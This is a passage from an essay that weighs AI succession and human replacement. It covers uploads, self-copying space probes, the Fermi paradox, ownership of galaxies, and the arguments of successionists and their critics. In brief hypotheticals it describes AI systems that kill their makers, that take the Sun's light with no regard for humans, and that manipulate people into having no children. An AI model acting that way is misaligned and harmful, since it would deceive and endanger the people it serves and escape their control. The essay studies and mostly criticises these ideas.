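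People who relied on machine parts to think would be in a weaker position, because they would need whoever maintained the parts. Zheng and Meister recall that the major companies behind artificial retinas went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Those patients lost a little artificial vision, but someone whose memory or reasoning ran on a company's chip could lose much more, and might agree to almost any new terms to keep it running. If the biological part of the brain kept shrinking until it contributed nothing, machines would have replaced the person too gradually for anyone to say when it happened, even if a living body remained.

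Uploading is the only form of merging that could remove the speed limit on human thought. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would think at about 10,000 bits per second instead of 10. Uploading is also replacement by definition, at least of the biological population, and whether uploads would make up for that loss is a separate question. Software is easy to copy and edit, so an employer could make a million copies of the most diligent upload and remove their desire for time off. Uploads who refused such changes would have to compete with those copies and with AI that had never been human.

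## Machines spreading into space, with or without humans

Clynes and Kline wanted to alter people so that they could live away from Earth, but most later plans for reaching other stars involve sending machines. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away. Voyager 1, which travels at about 17 kilometres a second, would take about 75,000 years to cover that distance, and a ship at 1% of the speed of light would take more than 400. People on board would have to eat, breathe and raise children the whole way, while a machine could switch itself off until it arrived.

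Radiation is another obstacle. An astronaut behind the shielding of the spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover to Mars would have received about 0.66 sieverts in a year, more than the 0.6 that NASA allows in a whole career. Thicker walls would help, but the ship would have to accelerate the extra mass. Radiation damages electronics too, but a machine can carry spare parts and backup copies of its software.

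People might still be able to make the trip. The critic Adam Kirsch has written that no organic life form will ever be durable enough, but in *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) objects that Kirsch gives no argument for this and ignores a large technical literature. Ćirković has a point, since a crew's distant descendants might arrive, or machines might carry frozen embryos. But machines would probably travel first, because they would be much lighter and easier to keep going.

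### Thirty-seven doublings

If a probe could copy itself, it and its copies could settle the whole Galaxy. It would land on an asteroid, mine it, build a factory and launch new probes, which would do the same elsewhere. Such machines are called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself.

If each probe copies itself once per generation, the number of probes doubles each time. After 37 doublings, a single probe would become 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, more than the 100 billion stars in a low estimate for the Milky Way. If the Galaxy has 250 billion stars, one more doubling would be enough. In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas designed a probe that would need 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, 37 generations of copying would take 18,500 years. Crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light years at 1% of the speed of light would take 10 million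 years, so most of the time needed to spread across it would be spent travelling.

In practice, probes in the middle would run out of unvisited stars, and only those at the edge could keep spreading. If a probe took 1,000 years to fly each hop of 10 light years and 500 years to copy itself, the probes would cross the Galaxy in 15 million years, less than a five-hundredth of the Galaxy's age.

### Six hours of sunlight

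In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Their two general assumptions were that people will learn to do anything that happens in nature and that they can automate any task they can do.

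Their probe carries a 30-gram "replicator", which lands and starts copying itself. They chose this mass partly because the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn can grow into a tree that produces more acorns. As a cautious upper limit, they also considered Freitas's 500-tonne replicator.

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and generators in orbit around the Sun. Machines take Mercury apart to build it. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to lift material into orbit, and turn it into more collectors, which power further lifting. Each batch takes five years to process and place, but growth is exponential, so the planet is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

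Fixed launchers then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies, and each probe needs a rocket only to slow down. The table gives the results for different rockets. The last two columns show how long the swarm would have to run at full power to launch everything.

| Rocket for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe with 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time for 30-gram replicators | Time for 500-tonne replicators |
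|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 750 years |

The version without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow probes on their way to very distant galaxies.

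Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They calculate that getting one probe to the most distant galaxies would require launching about 31, which they round up to 40. But this number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31 to the tenth power, or about 800 trillion probes.

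The replicator is at least as doubtful. An acorn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of plant evolution, and it grows in soil with air and water around it. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself, including its chips, from raw rock. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) urges more thought about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere. The calculation makes a good case that physics allows expansion on this scale, but it gives no date. It also suggests that people on Earth would lose the protection Pinker counts on once machines could make chips from an asteroid, because those machines would no longer need human workers.

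### Who goes and who stays

The same probes could spread through space in very different futures, and an observer in another galaxy might not be able to tell which one had happened. The probes could carry human uploads or embryos, or prepare places for people who come later. They could spread while humans stay on Earth, either under human direction or on their own. They could also spread after humans are extinct, whether the machines killed them or something else did.

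Ćirković argues that new forms of life needn't wipe out older ones. Bacteria thrived after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards lived on when mammals spread. These examples count against the idea that replacement is a law of evolution. But large groups such as bacteria survive more easily than a single species like *Homo sapiens*, and all our closest relatives, including the Neanderthals, are extinct. Many microbes that oxygen poisons survive only in places such as mud and animal guts.

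Humans who stayed behind would also depend on what the machines did with the Sun. A complete Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance would block Earth's daylight unless its builders left a gap, and Yudkowsky doubts that an indifferent AI would make that kind of small sacrifice.

### Musk's bootloader

In August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this outcome was unfortunately becoming more probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is not needed after that. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces his worry to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk told him that a colony on Mars could save humanity from a disaster on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there.

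On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, read it as a claim that people are building a successor species. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports both reactions. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reads the post more mildly, saying that Musk recast his old warning but remained concerned about AI safety.

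The context of Musk's post is a reason for some caution in interpreting it. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk had just adopted "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI, and had agreed to put it in the name of one of his companies. The post replied to a user who pointed out that Musk had used the term in 2014, so it was partly a play on his earlier line. Musk has also said in an interview that he wants humans to be "along for the ride".

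Still, his attitude had changed. In 2014 he hoped that people were more than a bootloader, while in 2026 he described how a bootloader could succeed. He didn't write that humans should disappear, and his words fit both a future in which humans own the probes and one in which they are dead. But his condition for success is the same in both, so people who care about the difference have a good reason to object.

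### Hanson's frontier

Even if the first probes served human purposes, their descendants might not. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition would eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever the founders wanted. He assumes that colonies have different aims, make their own decisions and can't enforce property rights over uncolonized stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first.

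Suppose that stars are 10 light years apart and ships fly at 10% of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. Some colonists stay at each star for 1,000 years before they launch new ships, and others stay for 100. The first group advances 10 light years every 1,100 years, and the second advances the same distance every 200. After a million years, the slower group is about 9,000 light years from home and the faster group is about 50,000, so the faster group occupies the frontier without having to defeat the slower one.

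Hanson measures growth at the frontier as G = N/A, where N is the number of "seeds", or colony ships, that each colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. If G stayed above 1, some colonists could give up part of that growth to travel faster, and they would pull ahead. This competition pushes G down to 1, so a colony at the edge produces only one successful new colony on average, however many seeds it launches. Colonists there put nearly everything into speed and into making seeds hard to destroy. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, one in a million survives when seeds are twice as hard to destroy.

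Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of selection needs many generations. In their plan, probes fly directly to distant galaxies, with at most two or three generations between the first launch and the last colony. A type of probe that multiplied 1% faster in each generation would be about 21,000 times as common as its rivals after a thousand generations, but only 3% more common after three. This is a strong reply. However, *Space races*, a follow-up, acknowledges that their plan isn't optimised for speed and that competition could push a civilisation towards other strategies.

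Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. We can infer little from his account of the frontier about what would happen around the stars behind it, because a civilisation that wanted many happy lives could expand almost as fast as one that wanted only to expand, and start creating those lives after the race was over.

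### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

Bostrom worried in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could remove consciousness. Uploads or AIs that worked for a living might replace parts of their minds with more efficient modules, and drop play, love and art if these brought no return. If the modules were not conscious, a civilisation could go on building, trading and exploring even though no one in it felt anything. He called such a society "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

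Torres calls this normative extinction, and it could happen without anyone choosing it. But it requires consciousness to use resources that an unconscious system could save. Evolution has kept consciousness in humans and probably in many other animals, which may mean that it is useful or that it comes automatically with certain kinds of thinking. In either case, competition might preserve it. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, so a civilisation might lose it without noticing.

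Having few generations of probes would give only partial protection, because software can copy itself thousands of times after it arrives, and minds could compete as hard around one star as between galaxies.

### Whether expansion breeds war

Torres has argued in the journal *Futures* and in Nautilus that spreading into space could make annihilation more likely. Colonists would adapt to different places, alter themselves and develop into many species with their own religions and politics. No government could keep order among them, because a colony would wait 200 years for a reply from another 100 light years away. Each would have to fear that the others were preparing an attack. Torres takes this reasoning from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a common ruler live in a state of war even when nobody is fighting.

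In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković replies that Torres attributes human drives to beings who may not have them. Aggression and attachment to territory come from natural selection, and designed minds could do without them. He adds that interstellar war would rarely be worthwhile, because attackers would face a long and expensive journey and the defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for. Even if people had settled 99% of the Galaxy, billions of stars would remain unclaimed.

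He also rejects Torres's suggestion that someone might build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting all the matter in more than 3,000 stars like the Sun.

Ćirković has the better argument about plunder and galaxy-destroying weapons. But Torres's colonists fight out of fear, so unclaimed stars elsewhere would not reassure them. They wouldn't need exotic weapons either. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a 35-tonne probe flies at half the speed of light. If it hit a planet without braking, it would release about as much energy as 116,000 megatons of TNT, dozens of times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. People 10 light years away would see the launch only 10 years before the impact, and they couldn't move their planet out of the way. The best deterrent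 might be to scatter colonists among many habitats, so that survivors could strike back.

Ćirković's point about designed minds is also weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the same reply, he argues that an AI whose goal was to build spaceships would leave more descendants than one whose goal was to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its values. That would still be natural selection, which could favour aggression as easily as the goal of building spaceships.

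Ćirković's political objection is more convincing. Diversity would also increase among altered humans who stayed on Earth, where enemies could reach each other far more easily. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing it on Earth too, and Ćirković finds that repugnant. He also distinguishes between settling the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours, and settling distant galaxies, where they take millions of years. Torres's argument is a stronger reason for caution about settling distant galaxies than for staying off Mars.

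### The silence of the sky

If machines can cross a galaxy in a few million years, we might expect to see some that other civilisations built. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), also by Ćirković, describes the puzzle of why we haven't as a gap between the short time that colonisation should take and the Galaxy's much greater age. Armstrong and Sandberg add to the puzzle by estimating that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies.

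Astronomers have looked for large-scale engineering as well as signals. A civilisation that captured most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that gave off more than 85% of its starlight as heat from such a civilisation. Their search could not have detected a few Dyson swarms in a distant galaxy, or machines that used little energy.

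*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) discusses three kinds of explanation for why we have seen no extraterrestrials: intelligent life is rare or short-lived, it spreads slowly, or it is already here and we can't see it. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) supports the second explanation, because exponential growth may be unsustainable. That could rule out rapid growth, but the 15-million-year journey in the example above needs only one doubling about every 400,000 years. The 2009 paper also correctly notes that the argument from silence is not strict proof, because its premises contain the word "probably". Evidence can still make something less likely without disproving it.

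*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) concludes that several civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could have existed in the Galaxy without detecting each other. This conclusion is reasonable for civilisations that fall silent when they die, but weaker for any that launched self-copying probes, which could go on spreading without them.

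The absence of any visible sign of alien civilizations is evidence against the idea that intelligent species often appear and usually build machines that expand conspicuously. It isn't evidence that AI usually destroys its makers, because an AI that killed its makers and then expanded would be just as visible as they would have been. We also can't tell from it whether intelligent species are rare, whether their machines stay at home or hide, or whether makers and machines tend to die together before any probes leave.

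The silence may also mislead us because of where we are. If expanding machines take over every planetary system they reach, a species like ours can arise only where they haven't yet arrived. We might not see them coming, either. Machines that set out from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about ten million years after the light from their departure. Alternatively, as Hanson suggested in 1998, a wave of colonists may have passed through long ago and left a few places like our solar system untouched.

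### Who would own the galaxies

The AI Futures Project published a Space Governance Plan with "AI 2040" and filed it under "Speculative Analysis". In the plan, machines expand into space on behalf of human owners. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to how the plan and the scenario's epilogue treat ownership. It argues that permanent property rights over cosmic resources would reflect how wealth was distributed before advanced AI, and that some people would buy up others' galaxies. The poorest would be rich by 2026 standards but would remain an underclass forever. The critic would be grateful for this future overall, but thinks people should refuse to accept its permanent inequality as a default.

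If people divided the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate equally, each person alive today would get about half a galaxy, or more than 100 billion stars if the galaxy resembled ours. If they divided them by wealth, someone with a thousandth of the world's wealth would get about four million galaxies. That person could hardly use so many, so an equal division would barely reduce the comfort of the rich. Making the division permanent is harder to justify than making it equal, because people alive today would be deciding for everyone who lives after them.

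Owners would also need a way to enforce their rights. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers the plan's proposal to set conditions for all departing probes, and extends it to include surveillance by a superintelligence on board. Without this surveillance, someone could break an agreement and profit for millions of years before the news reached other trading partners. Taxes for science or defence would be just as hard to collect.

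Rules that travelled with the probes would address the concerns of both Hanson and Torres, since colonists could no longer seize any empty star they reached, and each colony would have some assurance about the others. But the rules would have to be right at the start, because a mistake might spread as far as the probes, and nobody could catch up with probes near the speed of light to correct it. The plan would ban torture and slavery, and the AI Futures Project admits that defining them "might take non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A single group that launched without the rules could also undo much of the protection, so enforcement would have to begin before anyone left.

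One country might be able to decide who leaves Earth. Forethought's November podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. It also discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not use it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but its drafters did not have to consider machines that could dismantle Mercury in 31 years.

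## Whether capable successors would make up for the loss of humanity

If machines carried on without us and did everything better, it is not obvious that anything important would be lost. Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with sufficiently good AI, leaving no biological humans, would be acceptable or even desirable. People who don't hold this view may accept the same outcome for other reasons.

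The argument for succession has four premises:

1. The future is valuable because of the experiences, achievements and relationships in it, and it doesn't matter which species has them.
2. Machines could have all of these, and better ones than ours.
3. Preferring humans simply because they are human is a prejudice.
4. Humans and machines need the same resources, so keeping humans means fewer of the better lives.

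### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful version of this argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity to love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing. He thinks a designer could do better than evolution, which shaped people to survive rather than to be happy.

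Shiller's main moral premise is that we ought to make future generations much better off when we can do so without giving up much ourselves, even if different people would then exist. He defends it by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves richer by doing far greater damage to future generations. Climate change is an example. A different energy policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so many of the people who suffer from warming would never have existed under that policy. Most of us still think it wrong to cause the warming, so the wrong must lie in bringing about a worse-off population when a better-off one was possible. Shiller argues that the same reasoning applies to benefits, and gives us a reason to bring about a better-off population when we can.

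He concludes that once artificial beings could live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have artificial children rather than biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. Anyone who wanted natural children could still have them. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

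Suppose an artificial being needs a tenth of the resources a person needs and has a life ten times as good. The resources that now support 8 billion people would support 80 billion such beings, and total well-being would be 100 times as high.

Some critics would say that struggle and limitation give human life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever limits turned out to be good for their creations, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right ones. People don't teach children to mismanage money so that the children will enjoy being solvent later. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects designing new beings from scratch would be easier, and improved humans would still need farmland. He answers those who value variety by saying that artificial beings could differ from each other more than people do. A token number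 of humans could also stay on in small communities, much like the reserve of five hundred people described earlier.

Shiller accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd still has to say which assumption is false.

### Page, Sutton and Faggella

Successionism has better-known supporters in the technology industry. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander quotes a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday celebration because Musk preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

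Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues mainly that succession will happen. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, and that they won't stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings, whether AIs or augmented humans, to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose how to regard these successors and could be proud of them. But even if replacement were certain, that wouldn't make it good, and the lack of a single authority doesn't make it certain, because an agreement among the few countries that can make advanced chips might be enough to stop superintelligence.

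Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 where he presented the idea. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now, and asked whether AI could carry it further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but that doesn't show that they agreed with him, since one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool.

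Faggella ultimately values "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like "the spark of life". This standard is too vague to help much in telling a worthy successor from an unworthy one. A worthy successor is by definition one that people would be glad to make way for, so the dispute is over whether any AI could be one and how anyone would know.

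Some people welcome replacement, while others have only given up hope of preventing it. Shiller and Faggella would choose it even if humanity could safely stay. The AI company employee quoted by Teslo expects a benevolent AI to rule us, and would prefer something else but sees no way to get it. Other people would want AI successors only if humans were going to die out anyway. A workable treaty against superintelligence could change the employee's expectations, but it would give Faggella no reason to stop favoring replacement.

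### Whether machines could have better lives

The second premise requires machines to have lives that are good for them, and nobody can yet tell whether they do. Shiller is optimistic because artificial parts can already do some of what neurons do, so the right combination of them should behave as we do. He admits that such a machine might behave like us without having experiences like ours.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test for machine consciousness that checks, among other things, whether a machine can readily make sense of reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, observe that advanced language models could easily pass. Passing would be weak evidence of consciousness, because the models were trained on a vast amount of human writing about these subjects. A fair test would need an AI that had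 never encountered people's descriptions of their inner lives, but developers train today's capable systems on such material.

Alexander would also find it easier to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals, but it isn't clear whether a million copies of one model would be more like a nation or a single mind. He expects any intelligent machine to study physics, because physics helps with almost every goal. But art may depend on humans' particular social drives, and our love of music may be an accident of how our brains work, so an AI built ruthlessly for some other purpose might have neither.

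Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability could accept all these doubts and still favour replacement. In the example above, the artificial population had 100 times as much well-being as humanity, so even a 2% chance that its members were conscious would make its expected total twice ours. Replacement would also carry a 98% chance of ending all human experience and leaving no conscious successors. People could avoid this gamble by building the artificial beings and staying alive while they tried to find out more.

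That option depends on the fourth premise, about resources. Shiller writes about a single crowded planet, but machines that could live in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans. Taking the Earth as well would allow slightly more machines to exist without making any of them noticeably better off. Anyone who mainly wants future beings to live well can therefore have both successors and humanity, but someone who wants the greatest possible total of well-being will still see a reason to remove us, since the Earth could support many happy machines.

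### Prejudice or loyalty

Page's accusation of speciesism borrows a term from the animal movement. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in 1975 by arguing that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the sufferer's species. This is a good reason to treat conscious AIs well, but it doesn't give more capable beings a right to replace less capable ones, because a pig's pain counts however limited the pig's abilities are. Faggella has written of a being "above man as man is above rodents", a line that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Someone who uses such a ranking to justify replacing humans is closer to the people Singer criticised than to Singer.

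The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends the preference for humans more directly. She grants that a definition of value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not want her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks successionists ask humanity to accept much the same thing.

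Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference into her. Critics answer that aggression is hardwired too, and that people work to control it. They are right that biology alone can't justify a preference. A better defence is that most people still endorse their love for particular people after careful thought, but often come to regret hating outsiders. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that valuing something partly means wanting to keep that very thing, even if a somewhat better replacement is available. He allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh this, so his argument makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

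Loyalty also has limits. Parents may feed their own child first, but may not steal the neighbours' food to do it. Declining to create successors takes nothing from anybody, because the successors don't exist yet. If billions of conscious AIs did exist, they would have claims of their own, and loyalty to humans couldn't justify ignoring those claims. People who want to keep the world mainly human therefore have a strong reason to settle the question before anyone builds conscious machines.

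### Rights and consent

Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are far more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams like ours. He expects that even Page would side with the humans, and he argues that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property come before any question of who is superior, and that aliens who would kill us for our planet are less superior than they think.

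Shiller avoids this objection by excluding force, but then his plan may not lead to extinction. Suppose 99% of people chose to have only artificial children, while the remaining 1%, about 80 million people, grew by 1% a year. There would be 8 billion humans again after about 460 years. Voluntary extinction requires practically everyone to agree, and their descendants to keep agreeing. Otherwise, either humanity survives or someone has to stop those who disagree from having children.

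A successionist can reply that extinction need not violate anyone's rights, because rights belong to individuals. Everyone alive today has a right not to be killed, but nobody has a right to have humans exist in the year 3000. This is a good reply, but people who have no right to a particular future may still have a right to a say in it. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only through force or trickery. He leaves out persuasion, which would be legitimate. But an AI able to persuade billions of people to give up having children might also be able to manipulate them into it, and it would be hard to tell which it had done.

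### Descendants and invaders

Panickssery would accept very gradual change in humans, provided each generation came from the one before and approved of the next. She contrasts the way apes evolved into humans with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Most people would prefer one story to the other, but someone who judges only by the result has no reason to, because both end with a clever and decent species in charge.

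Successionists can answer that ancestry and approval matter less than she thinks, since parents love adopted children and our ape ancestors never approved of us. Sutton compares AIs to children whom people guide until they "grow into their own beings", and Moravec called them his mind children. Some people might come to love an AI more than they would a child of their own.

But parents choose to have their children, and doing so doesn't usually take away the future of other people's children. If AI replaced humanity, a few companies would have created the successors, and everyone else's children would lose their future. The comparison with children would be more convincing if AIs joined human families instead of ending them. Replacing humanity gradually wouldn't remove this problem, just as replacing a brain slowly doesn't guarantee that the same person survives. A gradual change could still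 take everyone's future away if the people living through it had no real chance to refuse.

### An heir for a doomed humanity

Lavazza and Vilaça, unlike Shiller, think that human extinction would be a terrible loss, and they propose artificial successors only as insurance. They imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that people could prepare for but not escape. People would use the remaining time to build robots to carry on after humanity was gone.

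Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her seriously ill daughter so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Each robot heir would receive a person's memories as stories, images and sounds, and would learn that person's voice, tastes and affections by observation. This would not require a brain scan. Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would probably not be conscious but would preserve part of what is valuable about humanity. The robots could add to knowledge, behave kindly, and perhaps restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

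There wouldn't be enough robots to copy everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to exclude criminals, and whether writers and artists should come first because of their rich inner lives. They doubt a vote could settle such questions, so they suggest that people vote to let a machine-learning algorithm choose. But an algorithm needs a goal and examples to learn from, and whoever supplied them would have to decide what makes a good successor, which is the question people couldn't agree on.

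In the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) raises the worry that the effort of creating AI successors would be better spent on preventing human extinction. He accepts that a fallback can be sensible but doubts that this one would be worth much. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who played chess brilliantly and wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He sees little more value in a world of unconscious machines. He thinks conscious robots would be much better successors. If they were also the same persons as the people they replaced, humanity would disappear while its members lived on, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction.

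The plan also depends on an unusual disaster. A civilisation that could build robots able to maintain themselves indefinitely could probably also build sealed shelters for a few thousand people, with air filters against viruses and cooling against the heat. Robots would be the only possible successors if those shelters failed too, but not otherwise.

### Whether an AI could be one of us

All these arguments treat humans and AIs as two separate groups. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "we" are when people warn that AI may kill us all. One answer, animalism, is that we are biological organisms of a certain kind. On this view, we could extend the group to species that evolve from *Homo sapiens*, but a digital AI could never belong to it.

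Another answer is that we are minds that persist over time through memories, intentions, character and perhaps consciousness. An AI with the right sort of mind might be one of us, and if only such AIs survived, we might not have gone extinct. On this view, an event that wiped out everyone's memories could also end our existence, even if every body stayed alive. Sauchelli doesn't choose between the two theories, but he doubts that AIs are among us even on the second, because he isn't yet convinced that a digital system can have consciousness like ours.

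Even if an AI were the same kind of being as us, humanity would not necessarily continue in it. If conscious aliens lived on after we died out, nobody would say that humanity had survived. An heir needs some further connection to us, like that between a child and its parents or an upload and the person it copies. Today's AIs have a connection to us because they learn from what people have written, but it is a weak one, since reading every surviving Roman text would not make a historian a Roman.

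### Torres on the name "successionism"

Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it makes support for a posthuman takeover look rarer than it is. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want newly made AIs to displace us from a larger group who want to become the successors themselves, through enhancement or uploading. Torres's examples from this larger group include Sam Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Some in this group say ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres calls this totally implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and could find better uses for the resources we consume.

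Torres is right that the label leaves out many people who hope for a posthuman future, and that someone who refused to upload might be no safer under former humans than under AI. But Torres infers a motive from a prediction. People who want uploading to be available, and who wrongly expect everyone else to be safe, are mistaken about the consequences, but that doesn't mean they want everyone else to disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. The prediction is also uncertain. People look after ageing parents and old buildings that are of no practical use to them, and posthumans who remembered being human might do the same for us.

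An earlier essay, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), points to an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether he would prefer the human race to survive. He eventually said it should, then added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. His hesitation is less sinister given the two meanings of "humanity", because someone who wants radical change would answer differently for each.

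### Why such ideas spread

Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionism would spread whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to see themselves as good, and the thought of becoming obsolete is painful. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes both discomforts and lets them see themselves as heroes. Successionists can build this story from familiar ideas, such as widening moral concern to new groups, guilt about the environment, and the belief that nobody can stop progress. Chatbots may help spread it, since some claim to be conscious and win people's affection.

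A commenter on the essay complains that Kulveit examines his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and says someone could write a similar essay about the AI safety movement. The complaint is fair because a comforting idea can still be true. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development. Even if successionism is most common among them, his explanation might be wrong, since people who already like the idea may choose to work on AI.

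One of the direct arguments in his appendix, which is more useful than the psychology, is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good one day, then treat it as support for whatever succession happens by default. Shiller's argument could be misused in this way, because he assumes that designers can give their creations whatever minds they choose, while today's developers can't reliably control their systems' goals.

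### What the public wants

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but most poll questions are about its speed or its dangers. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The wording differed in each poll, which may explain much of the range. In a September 2026 poll, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In a Politico poll, most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Landymore's headline overstates the result, because a person can think something possible without being terrified of it.

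Polls about superintelligence are closer to the subject. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all. The question combined these two positions, so the 64% could include both people who would welcome safe superintelligence and people who would never accept it.

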